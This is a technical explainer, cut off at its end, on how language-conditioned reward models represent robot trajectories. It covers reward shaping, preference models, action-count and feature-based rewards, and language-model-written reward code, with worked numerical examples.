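# How language-conditioned reward models represent agent trajectories

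## What the reward model reads and what it must tell apart

A language-conditioned reward model is a function, in most current work a neural network, that takes a record of an agent's behaviour and a piece of ordinary language and returns a number. The better the behaviour fits the language, the higher the number should be. Robotics researchers use these models to train robots on tasks for which nobody has written a scoring rule, and to sort recordings of past attempts. The record can be a few measurements, a vector computed from video or a written account, and each form omits some information about the behaviour.

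The training method is reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard formal model, the Markov decision process. At each time step t, the agent is in a state s and takes an action a, the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on both, and a reward function outputs a number rₜ. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the expected value of the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one attempt. A real robot has no direct access to the state, so its trajectories contain observations, such as camera images and joint angles, in place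 of states.

The simplest reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Every failed attempt then has the same return (Müller and Kudenko, 2026, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*), so the agent has no guidance until it succeeds by chance. Richer rewards speed up learning but take expertise to design. Language is easier to provide because anyone can supply it.

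The language given to a reward model can be an instruction to fulfil or comparative feedback, which is a comment on how an attempt should differ. In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Goyal, Niekum and Mooney gave an agent in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge instructions such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left". They added the instruction to the decision process as an extra element that stays constant for the whole task, and trained a network to estimate whether the agent's actions so far match it. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) uses comparative feedback. A person watches a robot make one attempt and types something like "move farther from the stove". The comment makes sense only relative to that attempt, and it gives a direction but not a distance. Yang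 and colleagues treat each comment as a preference for an imagined, improved attempt over the real one, and fit a reward function to all the comments so far. They use the language only during training, so the finished function needs only the trajectory.

One formula covers both. Write τ for the trajectory, z(τ) for its representation, and l for the language, which is either a single instruction or the comments collected up to now. The reward model computes

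r(z(τ), l).

The score depends on the trajectory τ only through its representation z(τ). *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng et al., 2023) also defines the reward function on a representation, in this case of the observation history, and adds a second representation, which belongs to the person giving feedback. People comment on what they noticed, and if the robot's representation omits it, the robot will attribute the comment to something else.

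### One attempt in three forms

A task from the user study by Yang and colleagues serves as a running example. A robot arm stands in front of a toy kitchen where a spoon hangs on the wall above a pan on the stove. The arm has to pick up the spoon without passing over the pan. Suppose that on one attempt it starts well clear of the stove, then passes over the pan and lifts the spoon off its hook.

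That attempt might be recorded as three numbers, (0.15, 0.22, 1), which give the average speed in metres per second, the average distance from the pan in metres, and success at picking up the spoon. These values are made up, but the researchers used the same three quantities to build their dataset for this robot. The attempt can also be represented as a series of camera images, each resized to 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 colour values. Each image is paired with 22 readings of the robot's own position and a 7-number action. A sentence describing the attempt might be "The gripper crossed above the pan at a steady speed and lifted the spoon off its hook."

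Each form stands for a family of representations. Hand-designed features are summary quantities that a person has chosen, such as distances, speeds, and the action-frequency vector of Goyal and colleagues, which holds the fraction of time steps spent on each possible action. They are compact and easy to inspect, but someone has to be able to measure them. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge that access to such variables is realistic mainly in simulators and specially instrumented settings, because in ordinary rooms they tend to be noisy, incomplete or missing. Bobu and colleagues object that nobody can list in advance every feature that some user will care about.

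A learned encoder doesn't need the list. It is a neural network that turns frames into a vector, called the embedding, and training determines what the vector retains. The large pretrained vision-language models (VLMs) now used to estimate a robot's progress from video are also in this category. An encoder that covers many situations needs many varied examples, and with too few it can rely on coincidences in the training set. If the kitchen light happened to be on in every successful recording, the model may treat the light as part of success.

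Written descriptions put the trajectory into the same medium as the instruction, so a language model can compare the two. Müller and Kudenko note that several earlier systems relied on a hand-made translation from environment states into text, which takes work for every new environment and is hard to do well for low-level movements. A VLM can instead write the description from images. With either method, any detail the description omits is lost. For example, "The robot picked up the spoon" is an accurate description of the attempt above, but it doesn't include whether the arm crossed the pan.

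### Trajectories that no score can separate

If two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ have the same representation, so that z(τ₁) = z(τ₂), then r(z(τ₁), l) = r(z(τ₂), l) for every piece of language l. Neither more training data nor a larger network after the representation helps the model tell them apart, because the representation has already discarded the difference.

The three-number summary already has this problem. The attempt above spent half its time steps 40 centimetres from the pan and half of them 4 centimetres above it, an average of 22. A second attempt could stay 22 centimetres to the side throughout, move at the same average speed and also get the spoon. Both would be summarised as (0.15, 0.22, 1), so the model must give them the same score, c. Under the instruction to avoid the pan, the second attempt should score 1 and the first 0. The model's errors are then |1 − c| and |c|, which add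 up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 0.5. In general, if two attempts have the same summary but their correct scores differ by d, the error on one of them is at least d/2.

Replacing the average distance with the smallest distance separates this pair (0.22 against 0.04) but can make another pair indistinguishable. An arm that passes briefly by the pan and an arm that stays over it can have the same smallest distance, yet the reward model must tell them apart to apply an instruction like "don't hang around near the stove".

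Whether a representation is adequate therefore depends on the set of instructions. Let r*(τ, l) be the score that the person would want. The representation is adequate for a set L of instructions exactly when z(τ₁) = z(τ₂) implies r*(τ₁, l) = r*(τ₂, l) for every l in L. If this condition fails, no reward model can be right on both trajectories, by the argument above. If it holds, a correct reward model exists. For each value of z, it can return the desired score of any trajectory that produces that value, because all such trajectories have the same desired score under each instruction in L. The averages in the example are adequate for "pick up the spoon" and for a comment about average speed, but not for the instruction the robot actually has. Bobu and colleagues state the same requirement when they ask that the human's true objective be "realizable" in the robot's representation.

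Learned embeddings are rarely identical, but nearly identical ones cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose two embeddings are 0.01 apart and their correct scores differ by 1. To score both correctly, the model must change its score by at least 100 per unit of distance somewhere between them. Camera noise that shifts an embedding by 0.005 there can change the score by 0.5.

Raw observations pass the adequacy test as long as the sensors caught the relevant event. But adequacy only guarantees that a correct reward function exists, and the builder still has to find it from a limited number of examples. Bobu and colleagues therefore define a good representation by a trade-off between letting a simple linear map recover what the human attends to and keeping the number of dimensions small. The designer decides how heavily to penalize each extra dimension, so the formula alone does not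 determine which representation to use.

### From score to training signal

Using the score directly as the agent's reward at every step can make stalling more rewarding than finishing the task, even when the score is sensible. For example, suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, success gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, and the model gives 0.8 to a gripper hovering beside the spoon. Hovering forever returns 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 + … = 8, while finishing immediately returns only 1.

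Potential-based reward shaping pays for changes in the score. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a potential Φ(s), any function that estimates how good a state is, and add to the environment's own reward the term

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for each move from s to s′. Hovering at 0.8 now earns 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08 per step. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, puts the general point this way: no cycle through a sequence of states can yield a net gain from the shaping.

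Now suppose the arm makes progress, with potentials of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in three successive states, and the next step completes the task. The potential of the final state is 0. The shaping terms are 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25, then 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, then 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. The first two terms reward the agent for progress before it completes the task. The discounted sum is 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.22 − 0.81 × 0.8 = −0.2, which is minus the potential of the starting state. The intermediate potentials cancel because each is added in one step and subtracted in the next, with the same discount. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the result for an attempt of T steps: shaping changes the return by γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so if the last potential is zero, every policy's return from that state shifts by the same constant and the best policy remains the best. Ng and colleagues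 also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any other form of added reward may make a worse policy optimal.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why the final state's potential should be set to zero. Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the final state to subtract the last one. Without the zero, an attempt that runs out of time beside the spoon would keep its bonus.

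A language score often depends on more than the current state. Goyal and colleagues define their potential as the probability that the actions so far match the instruction minus the probability that they do not. The cancellation depends only on successive values of Φ, and *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials computed from the history of states. Müller and Kudenko learn a potential from a VLM's judgements and restrict it to between 0 and 0.9, so that a success reward of 1 always gives the agent a gain on the final step. They argue that errors in such a potential slow learning but do not change the optimal policy, which lets them use a small, less accurate VLM.

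That protection covers only the preferences already built into the environment's reward. If the robot is rewarded for the spoon but not for avoiding the pan, adding a potential won't teach it a lasting preference for going around the pan. In much robotic work, the language score is the only reward, so there is nothing to preserve, and the agent has no reason to favor one trajectory over another if the representation doesn't distinguish them.

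The Bradley-Terry model deals with a different problem, which is how to get a score out of comparisons in the first place. People, and VLMs standing in for them, often find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to grade either one. The model turns scores into the probability of preferring A to B:

P(A ≻ B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)).

If the route around the pan scores 2 and the route over it scores 1, the predicted chance that someone prefers the first is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73. Training adjusts the scores to lower the loss, −log P, where P is the predicted chance of the choice the person made. Here the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the route around the pan and 1.31 if they chose the route over it. Yang and colleagues use this formula with the imagined improved attempt as A and the real one as B.

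The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged, so a model trained only on comparisons has no natural zero, and a score of 2 does not by itself mean success. The limit from the previous section also applies here. If two attempts have the same representation, the predicted preference is exactly 0.5 and the loss is 0.69 whatever the network's weights, so collecting more comparisons between them is wasted effort.

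### Measuring a score, and how far it carries

Two measures recur in the experiments. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduced value-order correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between a model's scores for the frames of an expert's video and the order of those frames. It is 1 when the scores rise throughout the video. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pearson correlation under the same name, which also depends on how evenly the scores rise, so figures from the two papers are not directly comparable. Kendall's tau compares whole attempts at a task. It is the share of all pairs of attempts that the model puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. If a failed, a partial and a successful attempt score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, two of the three pairs are in the right order and tau is 1/3. Both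 measures have weaknesses, the most obvious being that VOC involves only successful attempts.

A good result on either one means little unless we know how much the test differed from the training data. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes 22 kinds of change to a task, according to whether the change affects the images, the instruction or the required behaviour. The taxonomy is for policies, but its distinctions also apply to reward models, and five coarser levels are enough here.

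| Level | Change in the spoon task | Nearest category in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | "Grab the spoon, but keep clear of the pan" | Language rephrase |
| New layout | The pan sits on the other burner | Object poses |
| New object | A ladle hangs in place of the spoon | New object |
| New task | "Stir the pan with the spoon" | Action verbs |
| New robot or environment | A different arm, or another kitchen | Robot embodiment; visual or interacting scene |

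Handling a harder one of these changes does not imply handling the easier ones. Distance to the pan remains a valid feature when the pan moves, provided that something can locate the pan, and it transfers easily to another arm, but it does not help with stirring. Changes in wording are not necessarily easy either. Gao and colleagues found that open-source robot policies often struggled with changes to the instruction, even though their training had included internet-scale language data.

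Gao and colleagues change one thing at a time, while many evaluations change several. For example, the main test set of Liang and colleagues has 976 trajectories from three institutions and six embodiments, including human hands, and three of the six embodiments are absent from the training data. This test is demanding and closer to real use, but when a score drops, it is hard to tell whether the robot, the camera angle or the task was responsible.

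### What a builder has to settle

The choice of representation depends first on which state variables the robot or simulator can measure. If the pan's position is available at every step, a hand-designed distance may be enough for the spoon task, and it is easy to check. If only a camera is available, information about the pan has to be extracted from the pixels, which leaves a choice between an encoder and a description.

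The next step is to define the set of instructions, because a representation can be adequate only relative to one. To test a representation, the builder can list the instructions and comments that users are likely to give, then look for pairs of attempts that deserve different scores under some instruction but have the same or nearly the same representation. One such pair is enough to rule out the representation for that instruction. If users may say anything, no short list of features will pass this test, and the builder has to use a richer representation and accept that it needs more data.

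Last, the builder has to know whether the score is needed during the attempt or only afterwards. A model that sorts recordings can use the full trajectory, but one that rewards each step as it happens has only the prefix, the part of the trajectory up to that moment. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stronger evidence and online use, and add that large VLMs are often too slow to run at every control step. With a prefix, the indistinguishability argument applies at each moment. Until the arm reaches the stove, an attempt that will cross the pan and one that will go round it may be identical, in which case they must get the same score.

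## Scoring action counts and named features

A hand-designed representation can be as small as a list of how often the agent pressed each button. Goyal and colleagues used such a list in their 2019 reward model, LEARN (LanguagE-Action Reward Network). LEARN first trains a network on recorded play to recognize which actions go with which descriptions, then uses the network's output to give a new agent extra reward while it learns a task.

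### From recorded play to a matching score

The training data came from 20 recordings of people playing Montezuma's Revenge, about 183,000 frames in total. The researchers cut 2,708 three-second clips from them and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to write the instruction they would give a friend to get the friend to play that way. After discarding sets that contained generic remarks such as "Good game!", the researchers had 6,870 descriptions, some with spelling mistakes.

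To make a training example, the program picks two time steps i < j at random from a clip and keeps the actions between them. The game has 18 possible actions, including left, jump, jump-left and doing nothing, so the segment becomes an action-frequency vector f of 18 fractions. A positive example pairs this vector with the clip's own description. For a negative example, the program either replaces the description with a random one from the rest of the data or keeps the description and replaces the vector with a random one. Because many clips show a player going left, a random description can fit by chance, so some of the pairs with swapped descriptions must be mislabeled. The procedure yielded 160,000 training pairs from 14 of the level's 24 rooms and 40,000 validation pairs from the other ten.

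The classifier encodes f with a few fully connected layers and the sentence with a separate language network. It then joins the two vectors and outputs the probability that the actions and the description are related, p_R, and the probability that they are unrelated, p_U. Each action is represented only by its position in the list, so the network must learn from the data which position goes with the word "down".

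### What one action earns

During reinforcement learning, the vector f_t covers all the agent's actions since the start of the attempt. The potential is

Φ(f_t) = p_R(f_t) − p_U(f_t),

which lies between −1 and 1, and the language reward is γΦ(f_t) − Φ(f_{t−1}). The agent receives this reward, multiplied by a weight λ, on top of the game's own.

Given the experiment's instruction "go to the left and then go down the ladder", an agent might press left six times and then down four times. Its vector would be 0.6 for left, 0.4 for down and 0 for the other 16 actions. If p_R rises from 0.65 after nine actions to 0.70 after the tenth (both values are made up), the potential rises from 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 to 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 1, the tenth action earns a reward of 0.99 × 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.096.

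An agent that presses down four times and then left six times reverses the instructed order but ends with the same vector and the same potential of 0.40. Its rewards for individual steps can differ from those of an agent that follows the instruction, because their vectors differ until the tenth action. Both agents still receive the same discounted total, which depends only on the first and last potentials.

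Fractions discard the length of the behaviour too. One jump in ten steps and ten jumps in a hundred both give 0.1, so the vector cannot represent "jump once". Later actions also change the vector less, because the t-th action moves any component of f by at most 1/t.

Ng and colleagues proved their guarantee for potentials that depend on the current state, but the game's state doesn't include the history of the agent's actions. Goyal and colleagues add this history by defining a larger decision process whose state is the pair (s, g), where g holds the number of times the agent has taken each action. The game's transitions and rewards don't depend on g, so the best achievable return from (s, g) equals that from s, and a policy that was optimal in the original game is still optimal in the larger one. The potential is now a function of the state, so the original theorem applies. The original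 optimal policies therefore remain optimal after shaping, though the shaped problem may also have optimal policies that depend on g.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, credit LEARN with extending potential-based shaping to action frequencies. However, LEARN's published formula does not set the final potential to zero, which the guarantee requires. Without this correction, and with λ = 1, an attempt that runs out of time with a potential of 0.8 gets a larger final reward than one that reaches the goal at the same moment with a potential of −0.6, because the successful attempt gets only 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

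### Fifteen tasks in Montezuma's Revenge

Each of the 15 tasks had a fixed start and a fixed goal, and the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Workers wrote three descriptions of a reference route for each task, and the agent learned from the descriptions without access to the route. It trained for 500,000 time steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers repeated the training ten times for each description, and ten times for each task without language. They chose λ and the language encoder for each task based on performance on the other 14 tasks.

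On average across tasks, agents with the language reward completed 1,529 successful episodes, and agents without it completed 903. This is a gain of about 69% (1,529.43 / 903.12 = 1.69), although the paper reports it as 60%. The agents with the language reward reached 903 successes after 358,464 steps, 28% fewer than the agents without it needed.

These averages can mislead, because the tasks varied so much in difficulty that the areas under their learning curves differed by orders of magnitude. A few easy tasks can dominate a mean count of episodes. The tests on individual tasks are better evidence. By area under the learning curve, which measures how quickly the agent learns, language helped significantly on 11 tasks, hurt on one and made no significant difference on three. When the finished policies ran for 10,000 more steps without further learning, those trained with language did significantly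 better on eight tasks and not significantly differently on the other seven.

To find out what the network had picked up, they measured the rank correlation between each action's frequency and the network's prediction over the course of training. A selection:

| Task | Description | Jump | Right | Left | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | "climb down the ladder" | −0.58 | −0.61 | −0.55 | 0.07 |
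| 6 | "go to the left and then go down the ladder" | −0.26 | −0.31 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 6 | "move to the left and go under the skulls" | −0.25 | −0.48 | 0.27 | −0.63 |
| 14 | "Jump once then down" | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 14 | "go down the rope and to the bottom" | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

For the ladder in task 4, the reward's correlation with the down action is barely positive and its correlations with all the other actions are strongly negative, so the reward seems to work mainly by discouraging the wrong actions. In task 6, the second description leaves out the climb, and the correlation with down drops from 0.36 to −0.63. The network interpreted that description correctly, but the description was a poorer guide to the task and brought no significant gain, while the other two did.

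The language reward made learning significantly worse only on Task 14. The description "Jump once then down" correlates with the left action, which it doesn't mention, and hardly at all with jump. Goyal and colleagues found noisy associations for "jump" descriptions in general. They suspect this is because the jump action usually appears alongside movement to the left or right, and because people use much the same words for jump, jump-left and jump-right, which are three separate entries in the vector.

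### Why counting was enough, and where it stops

The method worked even though many of the descriptions mention ladders, ropes and skulls, and the vector contains none of them. Goyal and colleagues suggest in a footnote that this is because most objects in the game allow only one kind of interaction. An agent that presses down a lot is probably on a ladder or a rope, so the button presses indirectly indicate the object. The fixed start, goal and layout of each task also help, because the same mix of buttons leads to the goal every time.

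*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) reimplemented LEARN as a baseline in BabyAI, a grid world that places objects anew for each attempt. "Go to the red ball" can call for a left or a right turn depending on where the ball is, so action frequencies are weak evidence of whether the agent is following the instruction. LEARN did not repeat its earlier success. *ELLA* gives the changing layouts as one reason, but the test also changed the language. The classifier learned from simple instructions such as "go to a red key" and then had to judge compound ones such as "put the yellow ball next to a purple key", so the result does not show how much the action-frequency representation contributed.

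Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out objects and the order of actions. Leaving out objects would make it fail in the spoon task, because the same arm movements can cross the pan or avoid it depending on where the pan is, and a record of actions alone is identical in both cases.

Actions are also harder to count for robot arms because they are continuous. An arm that receives seven real numbers at each step will almost never receive the same seven twice, so nearly every action has a count of one. Sorting each number into ten bins gives 10⁷ possible actions, far too many to count in one attempt. Counting the bins separately for each number needs only 70 counts but no longer records which movements happened together.

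Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, measured how much harm ignoring order can do. They returned to Montezuma's Revenge with longer tasks, each described by several sentences in sequence, and a stronger baseline that combined PPO with random network distillation (RND), which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. They mostly used simulated reward models, which followed fixed rules and compared the agent's behaviour with known target routes, instead of a trained one.

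| Agent | Area under the learning curve | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | all failed | 0% |
| PPO + RND | 0.550 | 100% |
| PPO + RND, reward for full matches in order | 0.608 | 100% |
| PPO + RND, smaller reward for partial matches in order | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| PPO + RND, reward for matches in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

When the reward ignored the order of the instructions, agents kept collecting the reward for the last sentence, which told them to walk through a door on the left, without first fetching the key that opens it. Huang and colleagues also trained a real reward model on video clips, and agents using it also succeeded in only 16.7% of runs. They conclude that earlier successes, including LEARN's, owed much to weak baselines. In their experiments, language did help plain PPO, which was also the baseline in LEARN's 2019 experiments.

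The shaping theorem does not rule out such a result, because it doesn't guarantee how soon the agent finds the optimal policy. The theorem also may not apply, because the training settings list a language reward clipped to between 0 and 1. If the clipping applied to the shaping term itself, the agent never lost a bonus it had gained, so the bonuses didn't cancel out as the theorem requires. The harm depended on the room, and in the easiest one, agents with a language reward learned faster than the strong baseline. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, a 2024 study of the same game, again found that rewarding behaviour that doesn't match the instruction does more damage than failing to reward behaviour that does.

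Later work on these tasks replaced the counts. *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Ramachandra and Yu, 2023) kept LEARN's descriptions and its 15 tasks but represented each clip by 15 frames, which a frozen image encoder turned into vectors. Its agents averaged about 1,760 successful episodes, against about 1,500 for LEARN. This gain of about 17% is modest for a change that restores information about both objects and order, and it fits the idea that button presses already contained most of the relevant information in this game. Goyal, Niekum and Mooney themselves moved to pixels in 2020 with PixL2R. LEARN's approach to reward shaping has lasted longer than its action counts. Müller and Kudenko still turn a learned score into a potential, and they keep improving that potential during training, which an extension of the theorem allows.

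### A weight for each named feature

Named features restore the objects by measuring them directly. Let φ(s, a) be a list of features of a state and action, such as the distance to the pan (this lower-case φ is unrelated to the potential Φ). A linear reward gives each feature a weight:

r = w · φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … .

Summing the features over all steps gives the trajectory representation n(τ). The trajectory's score is w · n(τ), where the language determines the weights w.

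In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) built such a model for unrestricted comments. In their game, a learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a field and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Only a teacher could see the values, and after each round the teacher could type anything. An object's colour determined whether it was good or bad, and its shape determined how good or bad, so nine weights, one for each combination of colour and shape, described the teacher's preferences. The researchers collected ten rounds from each of 104 human pairs, then replaced the human learner with a program.

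The program splits each message at its punctuation and extracts a sentiment ζ and a target vector f from each piece. An off-the-shelf sentiment tool produces ζ, which is scaled to run from −30 to 30. The vector f records the features that the sentiment is about. A small classifier, trained on 685 labelled comments, sorts the pieces into three forms, and the form determines f.

| Form | Example | Sentiment | Target features |
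|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" | +17 | What the learner just collected |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | +17 | The objects in that corner |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | −16 | The features named |

Evaluative comments appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive ones in 34% and imperative ones in 6%. Teachers tended to start by describing what they wanted and to move on to praise as the learner improved.

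The weights come from Bayesian linear regression, which treats sentiment as f · w plus random noise with variance ½. Before any comment, each weight has a mean of 0 and a variance of 25, so about 95% of its probability lies between −10 and 10. If the first comment is "The light-blue squares are high valued", with sentiment 13, the target is a single feature. The mean of that feature's weight rises to 13 × 25/25.5, or about 12.7, and the weight's standard deviation falls from 5 to 0.7.

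Praise is less precise. Suppose instead that the learner has picked up three blue squares and two pink circles, and the teacher's first comment is praise with sentiment 17. The program scales the target to (0.6, 0.4), and the update raises the two weights to about 18.9 and 12.6. The circles get credit even if only the squares pleased the teacher, and correcting that error takes comments on other mixtures.

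Sumers and colleagues compared three learners. The "literal" one works as just described. The "pragmatic" one adds two assumptions about how people talk. It treats a neutral mention as mild approval, because someone who types only "pink circles" usually means that pink circles are good. The literal learner would move that weight toward zero. The pragmatic learner also gives a negative update to features that a comment leaves out, because it assumes that people mention what matters. The third learner is a small neural network that takes the words of the message and the feature counts of the trajectory and predicts all nine weights. The researchers trained it on 388 rounds from the human games, plus extra examples made by swapping colours and shapes in those rounds.

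In live games with new human teachers, the literal learner averaged 34.7% of the highest possible score, the network 35.0% and the pragmatic learner 42.8%. Human learners, who could see their points after each round, had reached 44.3%. The pragmatic learner scored significantly higher than both the literal learner and the network, which did not differ significantly from each other. The network did better than the literal learner when its comments came from many teachers, so individual teachers' habits of speech may have lowered its score in the live games. It also misinterpreted negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data.

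All three learners used the same summary of the trajectory, so the differences between them come from how they interpret language. The summary was also complete by design, because only colour and shape affected the score. The experiment therefore shows how well comments can set the weights once the right features are available, but not where a robot in a real kitchen would get those features.

In a follow-up, *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) studied which kind of language carries over to new situations. They simulated a guide who knows which mushrooms are good and can give a forager either an instruction about which one to pick or a description of what a feature is worth, for example that blue is worth −2. Instructions were better when the forager faced only the current patch, but descriptions were better when it had to choose on its own in many further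 patches, because the value of blue applies wherever blue mushrooms grow.

### Few examples and readable weights

Named features are attractive mainly because they need little data. Ten rounds of comments were enough to set nine weights usefully, while LEARN needed thousands of descriptions to learn what the words meant. A builder can also inspect the weights. If the robot keeps crossing the pan and the weight on distance to the pan is near zero, the builder knows what to fix.

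A linear reward can still express nonlinear preferences, because designers can put any nonlinearity into the features. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) follows Ng and Russell (2000) in making this argument. If the feature is the distance d from a pan, a linear reward can only prefer being farther or nearer. To express "stay about 20 centimetres from the pan", a designer has to think of using |d − 0.20| as the feature and give it a negative weight.

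Linear rewards over named features are still in use, but recent work is more cautious about interpreting their weights. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the observation that people teaching a robot can't attend to everything at once. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the mug away from a laptop but pay no attention to how near it comes to a person. The robot will still fit a weight to the mug's distance from the person. That weight will look as readable as the others, but it will reflect whatever the demonstrations happened to contain.

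Their method first sorts the features into well-taught, neglected and irrelevant ones, based on variation in the demonstrations and a language model's judgement of what is irrelevant to the task. It keeps the estimated weights of the well-taught features, discards those of the neglected ones and pushes those of the irrelevant ones toward zero. The robot then shows the person pairs of trajectories that differ mainly in the neglected features, explains what to look at and asks which is better. In simulation, correcting the weights beat the standard method of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, starting from the corrected weights and explaining what to look at each significantly improved the recovered reward.

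### How a missing feature shows itself

Better questions cannot help if the relevant feature is missing from the robot's list. The robot can sometimes detect this because no weighting of its listed features explains the person's behaviour well. The usual model of a human teacher gives a trajectory τ a probability proportional to exp(βR(τ)), where R is the reward under a given set of feature weights. A high β means that the person reliably picks high-reward trajectories, and β = 0 means that they choose at random. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the robot estimates β along with the weights and uses it as a measure of confidence in its features.

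Suppose the robot's only feature is path length, and a person chooses between a long and a short route ten times. The person takes the long route the five times a pan is in the way and the short route the five times the way is clear. No weight on length fits both sets of choices. A weight that made the long route 80% likely, for example, would make the ten choices about nine times less likely than a coin toss would, since (0.8 × 0.2)⁵ is about a ninth of (0.5 × 0.5)⁵. The best estimate is therefore β = 0. Once the robot also has distance to the pan as a feature, it can fit all ten choices, and the estimate of β is high.

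*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) applied this idea to human demonstrations of household tasks. When the robot had a feature for distance to a laptop, a demonstration that kept away from the laptop gave a high β on the correct weights. When a feature is missing, β is expected to be low, with belief spread evenly over all the weightings. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, the robot updates its weights as usual while its estimate of β is above a threshold. If the estimate falls below the threshold, the robot stops and asks the person to teach it a new feature.

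The signal can be wrong in both directions. A careless teacher also produces a low β, so *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) says only that a low value "may signal" a gap in the features. A gap can also leave β high. If the pan stood on the left burner in every demonstration, a weight on "keep right" fits the person's choices perfectly, and the mistake shows up only when someone moves the pan.

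Even a correct alarm does not identify the missing feature. A person can name it in a few words, so *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses spoken or written corrections to specify features and demonstrations to set their weights. The named feature still has to become a quantity that the robot can compute, and researchers increasingly use a language model for this step.

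## Having a language model write the features

When a language model writes a feature, its output is usually a short Python function of the robot's state variables. For the spoon task and the comment "keep away from the pan", it might look like this:

```python
def closeness_to_pan(gripper, pan, margin=0.20):
    # gripper: x, y, z at each time step; pan: x, y, z (metres)
    distance = np.linalg.norm(gripper - pan, axis=1)
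    return np.maximum(0, margin - distance).sum()
```

The function adds up, over all time steps, how far the gripper is inside a 20-centimetre margin around the pan. It gives different values to the two attempts that had the same average distance of 22 centimetres. If each lasts 20 steps, the attempt that spent 10 of them 4 centimetres above the pan gets 10 × (0.20 − 0.04) = 1.6, and the one that stayed 22 centimetres to the side gets 0. With a negative weight on this feature, the second attempt gets the higher reward.

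The function needs the positions of the gripper and the pan in the same coordinates. The arm's joint angles and known geometry give the gripper's position. The pan's position has to come from a simulator, or from a depth camera and software that recognizes the pan.

The code runs and computes straight-line distance correctly, but the feature should use horizontal distance, which ignores height. An arm that passes 30 centimetres above the pan gets 0, although the instruction was not to pass over the pan at all. Computing the wrong quantity correctly is the typical failure of generated features, and tests of the code alone will not find it.

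### Programs for the whole reward

Early systems had the language model write the entire reward, including the weights. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 an instruction and a description of the environment as Python classes, which showed how to look up the robot and the objects. GPT-4 returned a program that computes a reward at every step. On 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks, robots trained with these programs did about as well as, or better than, robots trained with expert-tuned rewards.

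Running the code and returning the error messages to GPT-4 cut the rate of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero. This feedback did not help with misunderstood instructions. Given the instruction to make a simulated four-legged robot lie down, GPT-4 wrote a program that made it lie the wrong way up. Someone had to watch the video and type a correction before GPT-4 wrote a program that produced the intended behaviour.

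*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the person with a search. GPT-4 reads the simulator's source code and writes 16 candidate reward programs. Each program that runs without errors is used to train a robot, and a fitness function scores the result. GPT-4 then revises the best program, using a record of how each term of the reward changed during training. The search lasts five rounds and is run five separate times, which gives 400 candidates per task. The final rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks.

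However, somebody still has to write a fitness function to measure success on each task, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it may not match what people want. They also replaced the automatic feedback with typed human comments when training a simulated humanoid to run. Most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred this humanoid to the one trained on the best automatic reward, even though it ran slightly slower.

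### Features from the model, weights from demonstrations

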